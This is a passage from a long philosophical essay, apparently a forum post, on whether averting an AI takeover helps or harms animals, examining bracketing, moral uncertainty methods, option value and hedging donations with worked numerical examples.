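Almost everything we do affects who exists, as in Greaves's case of the old lady. After a few generations, a future under human control and a future after a takeover would have hardly any animals in common. Clifton explains why this is a problem for bracketing. You can group together all the happy people who would exist only if you chose the first option, and do the same for the second. Each group favours a different option, so bracketing gives no ranking.

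The same happens with unhappy animals. Those that would exist only if humans averted a takeover are a reason against averting it, and those that would exist only after a takeover are a reason for averting it. The hens still count against safety work, but they are no longer decisive, because wild animals that suffer after a takeover would count in favor of it.

This reasoning assumes that never existing is worth zero to an animal. Some theorists think it makes no sense to compare prospects for someone who wouldn't exist in every outcome. Kollin and colleagues mention getting round this by matching different beings across outcomes by the role they play in moral reasoning, but they suspect another kind of unit may suit their purposes better.

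Bottom-up bracketing also starts from individuals. You drop each individual whose prospects are unclear, then add up the effects on those who remain. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), another entry in the forum's competition, offers a version centred on persons as a response to cluelessness.

Kollin and colleagues also define the bottom-up version, but reject it because it can recommend an option that is certain to be worse overall. Suppose project A gives 1 unit to a hen and 10 units to one of two fish, while project B gives 20 units to the other fish. Nobody knows which fish each project would help, but A is worth 11 units in total and B is worth 20 either way. Neither project is clearly better for the first fish, or for the second, so the bottom-up version sets both fish aside and recommends A because it helps the hen. Bracketing with the largest groups avoids this, because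 B is clearly better for the three animals together.

### Places and times, and a sniper

Kollin and colleagues suggest small regions of space and time as an alternative unit, such as a square metre of seabed during one hour in the year 2300. The region's value is the welfare of whoever is there, so it doesn't matter that a different cod would be there after a takeover. Since nobody knows which future would give that region a higher value, bracketing sets it aside, along with most of the far future. Mainly near-term effects remain, and the paper concludes that bracketing favours near-term charity.

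Clifton concedes that places don't seem to matter morally, but thinks they may still be the best units available.

It is far from clear that the effects on farmed animals would still determine the answer. If humans avert a takeover, a chicken shed in 2040 is full of hens. If they don't, its site might be bare rock or a meadow full of insects. To compare these outcomes, the donor may have to judge insects' lives, which she was trying to avoid. A shed packed with hens is probably worse than any meadow, but the fields that grow the hens' feed cover far more land than the sheds do.

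The example also assumes that the donor's support makes a takeover less likely. Kollin and colleagues think we often can't know whether attempts to prevent a catastrophe make it less likely. Research on dangerous pathogens might help someone build a weapon, and publicity about a risk might give bad actors ideas. If the donor can't tell whether her support raises or lowers the risk of takeover, she can't tell whether it harms farmed animals, so she sets that effect aside too. She would then favor the campaign for hens because it helps hens.

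Buhler tests these ways of grouping with the case of a sniper called Emily. Firing will hurt her shoulder. The bullet may hit a terrorist who would otherwise harm others, or it may hit a child, and she has no idea how to weigh the two possibilities. The chance of hitting one of them is high enough that those outcomes matter more than her shoulder.

If she groups effects by individual, the child is a reason not to shoot and the terrorist's potential victims are a reason to shoot, so she can't rank the two options. If she groups them by place and time, Buhler argues, the effects of the child's or the terrorist's death are scattered over places she can't identify, so only the place where she feels the pain is clearly worse if she fires. On this grouping, she should hold her fire to spare her shoulder. That may well be the right choice, but a sore shoulder is a bizarre reason for it when lives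 are at stake.

Buhler then gives Emily a crystal ball, which happens to show a prison cell in Argentina. The cell is empty if she shoots and full of starving people if she doesn't, so bracketing by place and time now favours shooting. But Emily already knew that countless places would be better or worse depending on what she did. The crystal ball only let her identify one of them, and Buhler thinks this shouldn't matter. Starving people in an unidentified cell suffer just as much, so it is hard to see how a defender of this bracketing could justify counting only the places you can identify.

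Buhler compares Emily's case to charity, asking how the pain in her shoulder differs from the near-term benefits of an intervention whose long-term effects are unknown. Someone who ignores the unknown effects of the intervention has to explain why Emily shouldn't ignore those of her shot. One person he debated thought that the intuition against shooting disappears if Emily isn't sure the shot will hurt her shoulder. Buhler answered that not shooting would still be better for her in expectation, just as sparing termites possible suffering is better for them even though they may not be sentient.

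The loss on farms corresponds to Emily's shoulder in the worked example. It is much more serious than a sore shoulder, so ignoring everything else seems less absurd. But the donor bases her judgment on it only because she can identify it, even though she knows the effects on wild animals are probably larger.

### Twenty dollars and an unknown share

Buhler's resale case raises a doubt about bracketing even if someone solves the grouping problem. In this case, you choose between a sure $1 and a deal that gives you $20 plus an unknown share in a friend's business. If you set the unknown share aside, you compare $20 with $1 and take the deal.

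Buhler assumes that some workable version of bracketing recommends this, but he says he still feels conflicted and asks readers for their intuitions. Perhaps you should take the dollar, which is sure to leave you better off, even if that means passing up anything that could change your life.

If the expected value of the share could be anywhere from −$300 to +$300, the first deal is worth between −$280 and +$320. Maximality permits both deals, and the worst-case rule favours the dollar. Bracketing is the least cautious of the three rules here, because it requires you to take the first deal even though the unknown value of the share could far outweigh the $20.

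Suppose a donor treats humans and all animals as two groups. Supporting safety gives humans 20 units and changes animal welfare by between −36 and +20 units. The alternative is a project worth 1 unit to humans and nothing to animals. Bracketing sets aside the effect on animals because its sign is unknown, so it favors supporting safety, though animals might lose more than humans gain.

One difference between the cases favours bracketing. All the dollars go to you, so it seems artificial to say that part of your bank balance gives you no reason either way. Humans, hens and cod are separate beings, so it is more natural to say that the cod give you no reason while the hens do. But bracketing is meant for people who want to do the most good impartially, and they usually add up welfare across beings much as you add up dollars. If they find the $1 deal at least reasonable, they should also doubt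 that the loss on farms has to settle the question about AI safety.

### Bracketing moral views

In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, DiGiovanni (2025) applies the same method to normative views instead of beneficiaries. He defines a normative view as a combination of a moral theory, principles for forming beliefs and a decision rule.

DiGiovanni worries that someone who counts all consequences and estimates them with wide ranges can't even condemn kicking a puppy. The kick might outrage an onlooker into working harder at his AI safety job, and nobody knows whether that would be good or bad overall. If you average the verdicts of several moral views, one highly uncertain view can make the average unclear. DiGiovanni proposes setting aside the views that make it unclear and following the rest. One of the remaining views is "follow your conscience", which forbids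 kicking puppies, so you shouldn't kick them.

He thinks dividing by ethical view is less arbitrary than dividing by group of animals, because people who are unsure about ethics already ask what each view recommends before they combine the answers. But views can also be divided in different ways. In an example he credits to Kuutti Lappalainen, an engineer finds a dangerous flaw in a product and can either leak it to the press or report it internally. She gives 60% weight to a consequentialism that slightly favours people close to her, and 40% to virtue ethics. With those two views, both options are permissible. If she splits each view in two, for example by separating a virtue ethics that prizes honesty from one that prizes loyalty, only one option is permissible.

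Buhler questions why normative views should have this special status. Suppose you know what to do if an action's effects fade after about a century, but are clueless if they last longer, and you are unsure which will happen. The proposal doesn't let you set the second possibility aside, because this uncertainty is about facts. Buhler finds this a bit arbitrary. DiGiovanni agreed that some suspicion was fair, though he still favours using normative views.

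Our donor may be similarly tempted to ignore the possibility that insects and fish larvae feel anything. If they don't, far less is at stake in the wild, and the effects on farmed animals may be enough to decide her judgment. If they do, she can't tell whether the overall effect is good or bad. Bracketing normative views doesn't let her ignore this second possibility. Kollin and colleagues mention, as an idea for future work, setting aside *states of the world* that leave you clueless, which might let her ignore it. But she would then be acting as if insects felt nothing only because their feelings would make her decision harder.

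### Spotlighting

Mal Graham has discussed a simpler practice called spotlighting, in which you judge a project only by its effects on one chosen group. Unlike in bracketing, you ignore the effects on everyone else even if you know what they are. If the donor were sure that *p* was 0.9, averting a takeover would gain wild animals 80 units in expectation, and bracketing would favour safety. Someone who spotlights farmed animals would still oppose safety because those animals lose 10 units.

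Spotlighting has the advantage that it makes the choice of group explicit, but few people do it consistently. Buhler points out that anyone who strictly spotlighted farmed animals would want fewer humans and welcome a higher risk of human extinction. He presumes that the managers of the Animal Welfare Fund, which gives grants to animal charities, don't take this view because they and their largest donors care about other beings too.

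One of Buhler's correspondents proposed a parliament in which each representative spotlights one group, such as farmed animals or people at risk of malaria, and the representatives bargain over what to do. The correspondent expected the farmed animals' representatives to have more pressing priorities than preventing individual meat-eaters from surviving. Buhler doubted this, because he found it hard to think of anything that reduces farmed animals' suffering more reliably than having fewer humans to cause it. He argued that fair bargaining would require these representatives to ignore humans as strictly as those representing people at risk of malaria ignore chickens. They would then oppose AI safety work unless the other representatives offered farmed animals enough in return.

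## When moral theories disagree about the effect on animals

The representatives in this imagined parliament disagree about whose welfare to promote. People who care about the same animals can also disagree about what makes an outcome better or worse. Suppose two biologists agree that a lizard's life contains 60 units of pleasure and 50 of suffering. One weights the two equally and scores the life at +10. The other thinks suffering matters twice as much and scores it at −40. More research on lizards might not bring them any closer to agreement.

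MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) distinguish moral doubt from doubt about facts in *Moral Uncertainty*. They imagine Alice, who knows that £20 would buy four bed nets and protect eight children from malaria for two years. She still doesn't know whether she may spend the money on a meal out, because she is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers.

The worked example mixes the two kinds of doubt, because whether wild lives are bad depends both on what cod feel and on how much pleasure it takes to outweigh suffering. *D* is a difference in total welfare, so using it already assumes one moral theory. *Beyond Humans* uses moral uncertainty to argue that discussions of existential risk should consider all sentient life, but considering animals doesn't settle whether averting a takeover is good for them.

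### Four ways to judge the same future

Under the **total view**, a future is better the more welfare it contains, including the welfare of animals that would not otherwise have existed. The verdict depends on whether wild lives are worth living. The earlier figures were an 80% chance that a takeover wipes out wildlife and a 70% chance that humans shrink wild populations. With those figures, someone who is 64% confident that wild lives are worth living gets a *p* of about 0.60 and a total of +10.

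**Suffering-focused views** give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. If only suffering counts, no wild animal's life can be better than neutral, so the verdict is negative if a takeover would end all wildlife. If wildlife would survive, the verdict depends on whether humans would reduce wild suffering or spread it.

Someone who counts only suffering gets a *p* of 0.14 and a total of −82 if there is an 80% chance that a takeover wipes out wildlife. With the same moral theory but a 10% chance, she gets a *p* of 0.63 and a total of +16.

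*Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* takes a suffering-focused approach and finds the effect of human extinction unclear. If nobody controlled the planet afterwards, another species might eventually develop technology and farm animals. The post also cites Brian Tomasik's expectation that humans would settle space more compassionately than other animals would. Under painism, a view on which you can't add up the pain of different individuals, the post leans towards seeing human extinction as good for animals, because the most intense suffering may happen on farms and in laboratories. The number of mites that remain would not change this. The post warns, though, that we may underestimate how intense suffering in the wild can be.

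A related argument concerns s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. MichaelStJules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, pointed out that an AI with no interest in sentient beings might kill everyone and leave very little suffering. A commenter, steve2152, compared designing an AI's goals to throwing darts. The bullseye is a future of peace and prosperity, and a dart that misses the board scores zero. A dart that lands elsewhere on the board can be terrible, because the AI's goals then involve minds and feelings but are slightly wrong.

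steve2152 expects developers to hit the board even without safety researchers, since everybody wants AI to do roughly what they ask. Better aim would then reduce suffering. MichaelStJules wasn't convinced, because an AI closer to human values might also create more sentient beings or get into worse conflicts with other agents. He thought complex cluelessness was the appropriate attitude to research on teaching AI human values. Their discussion covered all sentient minds, including digital ones. For animals, a near miss might be an AI that had learned that people love wilderness and filled other planets with it.

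A third theory counts only **wrongs done by agents**, such as a farmer shutting a hen in a cage, and not harms such as a toad starving in a drought. This excludes most wild suffering but not farming, so averting an AI takeover leads to more wrongs. This is the most direct argument for the negative verdict because it doesn't require knowing whether cod have good lives.

This argument is weaker if AI systems are agents that can do wrong. An AI that dismantled the biosphere would kill more animals than humans could farm in millions of years, so preventing an AI takeover could prevent far more wrongs than it allowed. The argument also assumes that we should minimise wrongs no matter who commits them. Many people who think in terms of wrongs believe instead that each of us must avoid committing them ourselves. On their view, a safety researcher who helps humans survive doesn't wrong the animals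 that humans go on to farm, just as a surgeon doesn't wrong hens by saving a patient who eats eggs.

Some people think that **coming into existence does not benefit an animal**, even one with a good life, because an animal that never exists misses nothing. Most of them still think it is bad to create a miserable life. Under the total view, a 60% chance that wild lives are bad gave a total of −24. If future good lives count for nothing, the same 60% chance means that wild animals gain 100 units with probability 0.084, lose 100 with probability 0.516, and otherwise neither gain nor lose. With the loss on farms, the total falls to about −53.

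The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses what people with this combination of beliefs should say when nobody knows whether a life will be good or bad. Suppose a hatchling has a 90% chance of a life worth +10 and a 10% chance of one worth −10. Its expected welfare is +8. But if you set the good outcome to zero before averaging, you get −1, and creating the hatchling looks like a mistake. By that method, almost any risk of a bad life counts against preserving wildlife.

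Someone could avoid this by ignoring bad future lives as well as good ones. But then she would also lose most of the argument from farming, because nearly all the chickens that humans would farm don't exist yet.

### Acting on the most credible theory

Someone unsure about these theories needs a way to combine them. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) show how much the method can matter with the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She is 40% confident that only human welfare matters, 30% that vertebrates matter too but clams hardly do, 10% that all animals matter, and 20% that eating pork is always forbidden.

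If Kira follows the theory she finds most credible, she orders the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. If she chooses the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the clams, which have a 50% chance of being permissible. If she also considers how much is at stake under each theory, she probably orders the curry, giving up a little pleasure to avoid a risk of serious wrongdoing.

Suppose a donor divides her credence among three moral theories, each of which assigns a score to averting an AI takeover. The scores are invented, and the range for the suffering-focused view comes from the worked example, with *p* between 0.37 and 0.65.

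| Theory | Credence | Score for averting a takeover | Credence × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 0.40 | +10 | +4 |
| Only wrongs by agents count | 0.35 | −20 | −7 |
| Suffering-focused view | 0.25 | −36 to +20 | −9 to +5 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | −12 to +2 |

A donor who follows only the most credible theory, the total view, concludes that averting an AI takeover is good for animals, even though she thinks the total view is 60% likely to be wrong.

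Her conclusion also depends on how she counts theories. Some versions of the total view define welfare as pleasure, and others as getting what one wants. If she counts these as two theories, with a credence of 0.20 each, the view about wrongs becomes her favourite at 0.35, and the verdict changes to "bad" even though her beliefs have not changed. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a decisive objection to the rule. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman had proposed treating two theories as one only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they differ. But almost any two versions differ on some possible choice, so each would have a tiny credence, and the favourite could be a theory you are 98% sure is false.

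Gustafsson has since argued, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, that the rule can also lead you through a series of choices that is worse in expectation than the opposite series according to *every* theory you find at all credible.

### Averaging the scores

MacAskill and colleagues favour maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it under a given theory. For each option, you multiply its choiceworthiness under each theory by your credence in that theory and add the results, then choose the option with the highest total. They see no reason to treat moral uncertainty differently from uncertainty about biology or the weather, for which the standard advice is to maximise expected value.

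This method works well when much is at stake on only one side. Makins gives an example in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* of someone who thinks that eating meat is probably fine but might be seriously wrong. It seems sensible for her to skip the meat, since she gives up only a slightly tastier meal. MacAskill (2019) notes in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* that a number of philosophers have hoped for robust lessons of this sort. The question about AI takeover is harder because the stakes may be enormous on both sides.

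The donor's average runs from −12 to +2, so she can't reach a verdict, although two of her three theories give definite scores. Together, those two contribute −3 to the average. The suffering-focused view has to score above +12 to outweigh that, which happens only near the top of its range. She would reach a negative verdict if she could rule out scores that high, or if she put less than about 17% credence in the suffering-focused view and kept the other two in the same proportion.

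She should therefore check whether +20 is a reasonable score for that view. +20 isn't reasonable if she counts only suffering and thinks a takeover would probably wipe out wildlife. Replacing the range with −82 gives an average of −23.5. The higher scores are easier to defend if she thinks a takeover would probably spare wildlife, or that humans might one day relieve a great deal of wild animal suffering.

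A theory that can't compare two options can also leave the average across theories unsettled, even when someone gives that theory almost no credence. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.01% to a view on which nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's. She can save a hundred lives or prevent a different person's headache. The second view is compatible with any scores for the two options, including a trillion for preventing the headache, so some of the possible averages favour preventing the headache.

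They would avoid this by rescaling the theories so that each one's scores have the same variance, meaning they are equally spread out. The second view can then no longer produce a trillion, so saving the lives ranks higher.

A theory with definite but extreme scores causes a similar problem, which philosophers call fanaticism. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) explains that averaging across moral theories inherits this problem from expected value theory. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Humans kill insects whenever they drive or plough, but an AI that dismantled the Earth would kill every insect. If the score under this theory could be anywhere from −10,000 to +10,000, a 1% credence in it adds between −100 and +100 to the donor's average, and her other beliefs about animals stop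 mattering.

### Letting the theories bargain

In 2006, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The donor's parliament would have 40 delegates for the total view, 35 for the view about wrongs and 25 for the suffering-focused view. In the version Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer, the delegates negotiate and then cast one vote each. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so that a majority can't decide everything.

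If the delegates voted only on whether to support AI safety, support would have a 40% to 65% chance of winning, depending on how the suffering-focused delegates voted. The delegates can do better if they have several questions to decide. Delegates who care about wrongs might vote for safety if the others agreed to fund a campaign against cages. Delegates for the total view would have little reason to refuse, since they care about hens too. Such a deal can be a good way to choose what to do, but the delegates could accept it without agreeing on whether averting a takeover is good for animals.

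In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) formalized the bargaining with a formula by the mathematician John Nash. It selects the option with the largest product of the bargainers' gains, relative to what each would get without a deal. The bargainers never compare stakes across theories, so with only two options they can't defer to the one with more at stake. With many options, each can concede what matters least to it. In an earlier version of the paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism than averaging but tentatively preferred averaging overall. By 2024 they considered it an open question whether bargaining was better than a version of averaging that puts all theories on a common scale.

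### Do the scores share a scale?

The donor's average makes sense only if a point means the same under each theory. It isn't clear how she could know that a score of −20 for wrongs is twice as large as +10 for welfare. If she had written −11, her two definite theories together would have favoured averting a takeover.

Makins separates two difficulties in comparing moral theories. Theories may measure different things, such as welfare and wrongs, with no third theory to convert between them. Even theories that measure the same thing don't come with a fixed unit, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Some theories, such as the Ten Commandments, forbid acts without assigning any number to how wrong they are.

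MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons are easy. For example, one utilitarian theory might count only humans, while another counts all sentient creatures. Both treat humans identically, so a human life can serve as the common unit. If an animal's life is worth half a human's, a world with 100 humans and 800 other animals is worth 100 under the first theory and 500 under the second. Someone who switches from the first to the second should conclude that more is at stake than she thought, without valuing humans any less.

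The same approach helps less with the donor's theories. The total view and the suffering-focused view agree about what the lizard feels, but she can put them on a common scale in two ways. If a unit of pleasure has the same value under both views, suffering counts double under the suffering-focused view and the lizard's life scores 60 − 100, or −40. If a unit of suffering has the same value under both, pleasure counts for half as much and the life scores 30 − 50, or −20. Both scores represent the same theory, but the first gives it twice as much influence on her average.

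She could put the total view and the view about wrongs on the same scale by using the farms, which are bad under both. The loss on farms is −10 under the total view. If it is also −10 under the view about wrongs, the average runs from −8.5 to +5.5, and the two definite theories now lean slightly towards "good". She might keep the −20 by replying that a deliberate wrong is worse than an equally painful accident, but then she needs to say how much worse.

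If she can't compare the theories, she can fall back on equalising their variance. With only two options, to avert a takeover or not, this gives every theory that ranks them the same influence per unit of credence. The total view contributes +0.40, the view about wrongs −0.35, and the suffering-focused view either +0.25 or −0.25. The result is +0.30 or −0.20, so its sign depends on the suffering-focused view, whose ranking of the two options is unclear. Gustafsson argues that his objection to following a favourite theory also applies to this method.

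Makins would have her ask instead how much she would want to avert a takeover if a given theory were true. Her wants belong to one person, so she can compare them more easily than the theories' own scores. But they may also reflect her self-interest or a wish to see her grandchildren grow up. She could therefore use the method to work out what it is rational for her to do, while the effect on animals remained as unclear as before.

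### Doubts about the rules themselves

The donor may also be unsure which decision rule to use. Maximality lets her choose either AI safety or the campaign for hens, while the worst-case rule, applied to changes, requires the campaign. She can't combine these rules by averaging, as she combined moral theories, because maximality gives her a list of permissible options without scores.

Under a principle that MacAskill and colleagues call Dominance, you should prefer an option if it is better under some of the theories you find credible and equally good under all the others. The principle doesn't apply to her choice, because under maximality neither permissible option is better, but they aren't equally good either. If she treated them as equally good, even a 1% credence in the worst-case rule would oblige her to choose the campaign, despite her 99% credence in maximality. Cautious rules would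 then always override permissive ones.

Standards of evidence are easier to average, at least in principle. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that her evidence supports a *p* of exactly 0.43, which gives −24, and that it supports only the range from 0.37 to 0.65. The average runs from −30 to −2, so she reaches the negative verdict. With 0.57 in place of 0.43, it runs from −16 to +12 and she reaches no verdict. A defender of ranges would object to the first result because it relies on a precise number that she thinks her evidence may not justify. DiGiovanni's bracketing of normative views avoids averaging in the undecided view, but she could doubt that rule too.

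This looks like the start of an infinite regress. She is unsure about morality, then about how to handle that uncertainty, then about how to handle her uncertainty about how to handle it. MacAskill and colleagues answer that someone who can doubt at any given level can't necessarily doubt at every level at once. Human minds are limited, and even fourth-level uncertainty is hard to grasp. They sketch a method of going up the levels until you reach one where you have no doubts, perhaps because you have never thought about it, and then following the theory you hold there.

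The recipe gives every actual person an answer, but the answer depends on which principle she has never questioned. The donor concludes that averting a takeover is good for animals if she has never questioned following her most credible theory, and suspends judgment if she has never questioned averaging. The recipe would apply to her even if she doubted the recipe itself. MacAskill and colleagues accept this because they think no theory can avoid it. Someone could reject even the principle "deal with moral uncertainty however you see fit."

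## What to do under a negative verdict and under agnosticism

Someone who concludes that averting an AI takeover is bad for animals still doesn't know whether to support AI safety work, because averting a takeover is also very good for humans and she has to weigh the two effects against each other. An agnostic has to do the same, but with a range of estimates for the effect on animals instead of a single number.

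Suppose averting a takeover benefits humans by 20 units, and one unit of animal welfare is worth *k* human units. The overall change is then 20 + *kD*. The table compares someone who sets *p* at 0.43, which makes *D* −24, with an agnostic for whom *D* lies between −36 and +20.

| *k* | Overall change, negative verdict | Overall change, agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +8 | +2 to +30 |
| 0.7 | +3.2 | −5.2 to +34 |
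| 1 | −4 | −16 to +40 |
| 2 | −28 | −52 to +60 |

If *k* is 0.5, both the person who thinks safety work harms animals and the agnostic should support it. If *k* is 0.7, the first person should still support it, but the agnostic can't tell whether to. This is counterintuitive, and it happens because only the first person has ruled out the worst losses.

People disagree enormously about *k*, and the human gain of 20 units is as invented as the other numbers. If humans gain 200 units instead, safety work comes out ahead throughout the agnostic's range for anyone who sets *k* below about 5.5. Buhler accepts that someone could favour safety work because she thinks humans matter far more than animals or will vastly outnumber them, but he wants her to justify those claims given the deep uncertainty about both. He adds that safety work also has to do better than ways of helping humans that don't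 affect animals, such as treating cluster headaches.

### Where the two verdicts differ

The verdicts themselves concern only animals, so it helps to see what each recommends for animals' sake alone.

| Choice | Negative verdict | Agnosticism |
|---|---|---|
| Fund safety work to help animals | No | No clear reason to |
| Cancel a safety project to help animals | Yes, if nothing else counts | No clear reason to |
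| Make a human-controlled future better for animals | Yes | Yes |
| Study wild animals before deciding | Only if the findings could change the verdict | Yes |

The third row doesn't depend on the sign of *D*. If a takeover has a 40% chance, raising animals' expected welfare under human control (*H*) by 10 units raises their overall expected welfare by 6 units, however they would fare after a takeover.

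The sharpest disagreement is in the second row. Someone who reaches the negative verdict seems to have a reason to obstruct safety work and perhaps even to welcome human extinction.

### Reasons not to raise extinction risk

A biology student who planned to work on preventing pandemics asked on the EA Forum whether we should make human extinction more likely instead of less, since humans may go on torturing animals on a growing scale. *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* points to reasons given by Brian Tomasik and by Dzoldzaya, a forum user who answered the student, against making extinction more likely even if it seems good for animals. The post adds that finding extinction good for animals shouldn't much affect anyone's priorities.

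The most obvious reason is that extinction would kill everyone alive. Their deaths matter on any view that gives humans moral weight, and many moral views forbid killing people to increase total welfare, no matter how many animals that would spare from suffering.

Tomasik argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) that even if we concluded that catastrophes improve the far future, we should never support them, because so many other people care deeply about preventing them. We should instead look for improvements that everyone can accept. This reasoning applies even to someone who cares only about reducing suffering. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik argues more generally that agents with different values can each expect more from a compromise than from a winner-take-all fight. People who put animals first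 are a small minority and would almost certainly lose such a fight. The majority might ban cages in return for their cooperation, but not if they were known for wanting humanity to end.

They could also be wrong, since a small change in *p* can reverse the verdict. An extinction would make the mistake permanent, whereas a donor who changes her mind about a charity can stop giving to it.

A commenter in the student's thread questioned whether waiting is so harmless. The meat industry's defenses might improve as fast as its opponents' attacks, and trillions of animals would suffer while humanity learned more about its prospects. The commenter asked how this would look to someone who didn't know which being she would be born as, but would probably be a farmed animal. These objections weaken the case for patience, but they don't address the points about killing people or about cooperation.

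### Funding safety work or leaving it alone

These reasons are enough to rule out sabotage. Whether they also favour giving money to AI safety is less clear.

The argument from cooperation requires little. Tomasik thought we should probably oppose catastrophic risks when doing so takes very few resources, but he preferred to spend resources on promoting international cooperation over AGI, which had less funding and would produce its benefits more directly. In 2015, he added a note that he no longer supported efforts to reduce existential risks other than those from AGI. He still rejected causing catastrophes, so at least one person has held the position of neither funding nor obstructing such efforts.

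Tomasik called extinction caused by AGI "a very different matter", because he expected most AGIs to settle space and spread suffering there, as humans would. If he is right, a takeover would probably not end suffering. But digital minds would experience much of the suffering he has in mind, so his point is more relevant to whether a takeover would be bad overall than to whether it would be bad for animals.

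The chance that a negative verdict is wrong isn't by itself a reason to fund safety work. Someone who sets *p* at 0.43 and arrives at −24 has already counted the 43% chance that wild animals gain. Her doubts are a reason to avoid drastic steps, and she does that by not interfering with safety researchers.

Concern for people alive today does favour funding AI safety. If their deaths are a reason not to cause a takeover, they are also a reason to prevent one. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports doing more to reduce catastrophic risk, without assuming that future generations matter a great deal. Such analyses normally count only people, so a donor who cares about animals would still have to subtract the harm to animals, but the benefit she started from wouldn't depend on guesses about the far future.

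### Letting later people decide

Another argument for funding safety work is that people who survive can fix their mistakes. Philosophers and economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who co-founded the AI safety training programme ML4Good, used this argument against Buhler. He thought it unnecessary to forecast total welfare or estimate everything the value of survival depends on, because extinction removes all later chances to change course while survival keeps them. He wanted to preserve people's ability to solve problems.

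Buhler replied that this is still a claim about welfare. Keeping options open helps animals only if people eventually use them well, and believing that they will requires the kind of judgment call that Segerie hoped to avoid. Someone could value the existence of agents from Earth for its own sake, whatever they do to other beings. But she could no longer claim to reduce existential risk for the good of all sentient beings, and she would have to explain why her preference isn't arbitrary.

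Buhler seems right about this, and the worked example shows how much the argument requires. Suppose that if human control turns out badly for wild animals, later people notice and bring the loss back to zero with probability *c*. The expected change for animals is then:

100*p* − 100(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) − 10

If *p* is 0.43, this is positive when *c* is above about 0.42. It is positive throughout the agnostic's range only if *c* is above about 0.57, so we have to guess *c* instead of *p*.

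A share option is valuable to its holder because she both decides whether to use it and keeps the profit, whereas here humans decide and animals live with the result. In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, Bentham's Bulldog gives several reasons to doubt that humans would decide well. Nearly every past society committed atrocities, often without recognising them. Even if AI advisers told people the truth about ethics, people might ignore it, as many now ignore arguments against eating meat. A small group might seize power, or people might use AI to preserve today's values indefinitely, which would prevent any later correction.

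He worries more about wild animals than farmed ones, because most people would like to end factory farming if they could but want to keep nature as it is. So *c* may be lowest for the animals that matter most to the total. Survival also lets people seed other planets with wildlife, which later people might be unable to undo.

Humans have to survive to correct anything, so the argument gives safety work some support. It gives at least as much support to work that raises *c*, such as preventing a permanent concentration of power. Bentham's Bulldog also recommends building AI systems that reflect on moral questions and care about the answers.

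Segerie also worried that civilisation might collapse if everyone accepted cluelessness. He argued that something has to break the paralysis and that preserving options is a principled way to do it. Buhler agreed that something has to, but tentatively prefers to set long-term effects aside, as in bracketing. Although he has no idea whether sparing animals agony today is good in the very long run, he finds it much easier to justify than keeping humanity going and hoping that future people will know what to do.

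### Hedging

A donor who wants to support AI safety for humans' sake could try to compensate animals with a second donation. St Jules (2020), in *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, recommends judging whole portfolios instead of single projects. In his example, an anti-poverty charity benefits humans by 100 to 200 units, but its effect is between −300 and +50 on farmed animals and between −50 and +50 on wild animals. He adds enough work for farmed and wild animals to make the portfolio's expected effect positive for each of the three groups, so the donor doesn't have to weigh animals' interests against humans'.

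In the worked example, supporting safety could leave animals 36 units worse off. Suppose each unit of money spent on an animal project does animals between 10 and 40 units of good. To be sure of offsetting the loss at every value of *p*, an agnostic donor has to assume that the project does only 10, so she spends 36/10 = 3.6 units of money on it. The combined effect on animals is then between 0 and +164. A donor who is sure that *p* is 0.43 has to offset a loss of only 24, so she spends 2.4. The agnostic therefore spends more on her hedge than the donor who thinks safety work is bad for animals.

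St Jules points out that this treats the two effects as independent, which is the hardest case. If the animal project did the most good in the cases where safety did the most harm, she could buy less of it. For example, if each unit produced a benefit of 40 in those cases, 0.9 units would offset a loss of 36.

Nicolas Mace, a commenter, pointed out that if we can add up the effects on different groups, any portfolio that is sure to do good must contain at least one project that is sure to do good by itself. Here that is the animal project, which suggests putting all the money there. St Jules agreed that a risk-neutral donor probably should. Hedging is therefore of little use to a donor who cares only about animals, but it suits one who wants the benefit to humans and can't settle on a value for *k*.

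Buhler objects that nobody knows how large the hedge should be. If *p* could be as low as 0 and the animal project might be worth only 2 a unit, the donor needs 55 units instead of 3.6. The donor also doesn't know how much her money lowers the risk of takeover, so she can't tell what fraction of the loss she has to make up. The animal project also must not harm humans by more than safety helps them. And if the project might harm animals, buying more of it makes the worst case worse. A commenter, guneyulasturker, couldn't think of any project that is definitely good in the long run, and thought St Jules should have written question marks instead of numbers. St Jules answered that he had assumed only that each project has a positive expected effect on some group we can identify in advance.

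Even with better data, the size of an offset depends heavily on assumptions. Pagw, another commenter, tried to hedge a donation that saves someone from malaria. On pessimistic assumptions, that person lives another 60 years and keeps 10 farmed animals in existence at any time, or 600 animal-years. By one estimate, each dollar given to The Humane League, which campaigns against cages, provides 10 hen-years in better housing. Pagw guessed that this is a tenth as good as removing the animals from farms, so $600 would cover the harm. That is about a fifth of the cost of saving the life, which suggests giving five dollars to the malaria charity for every dollar to the hens.

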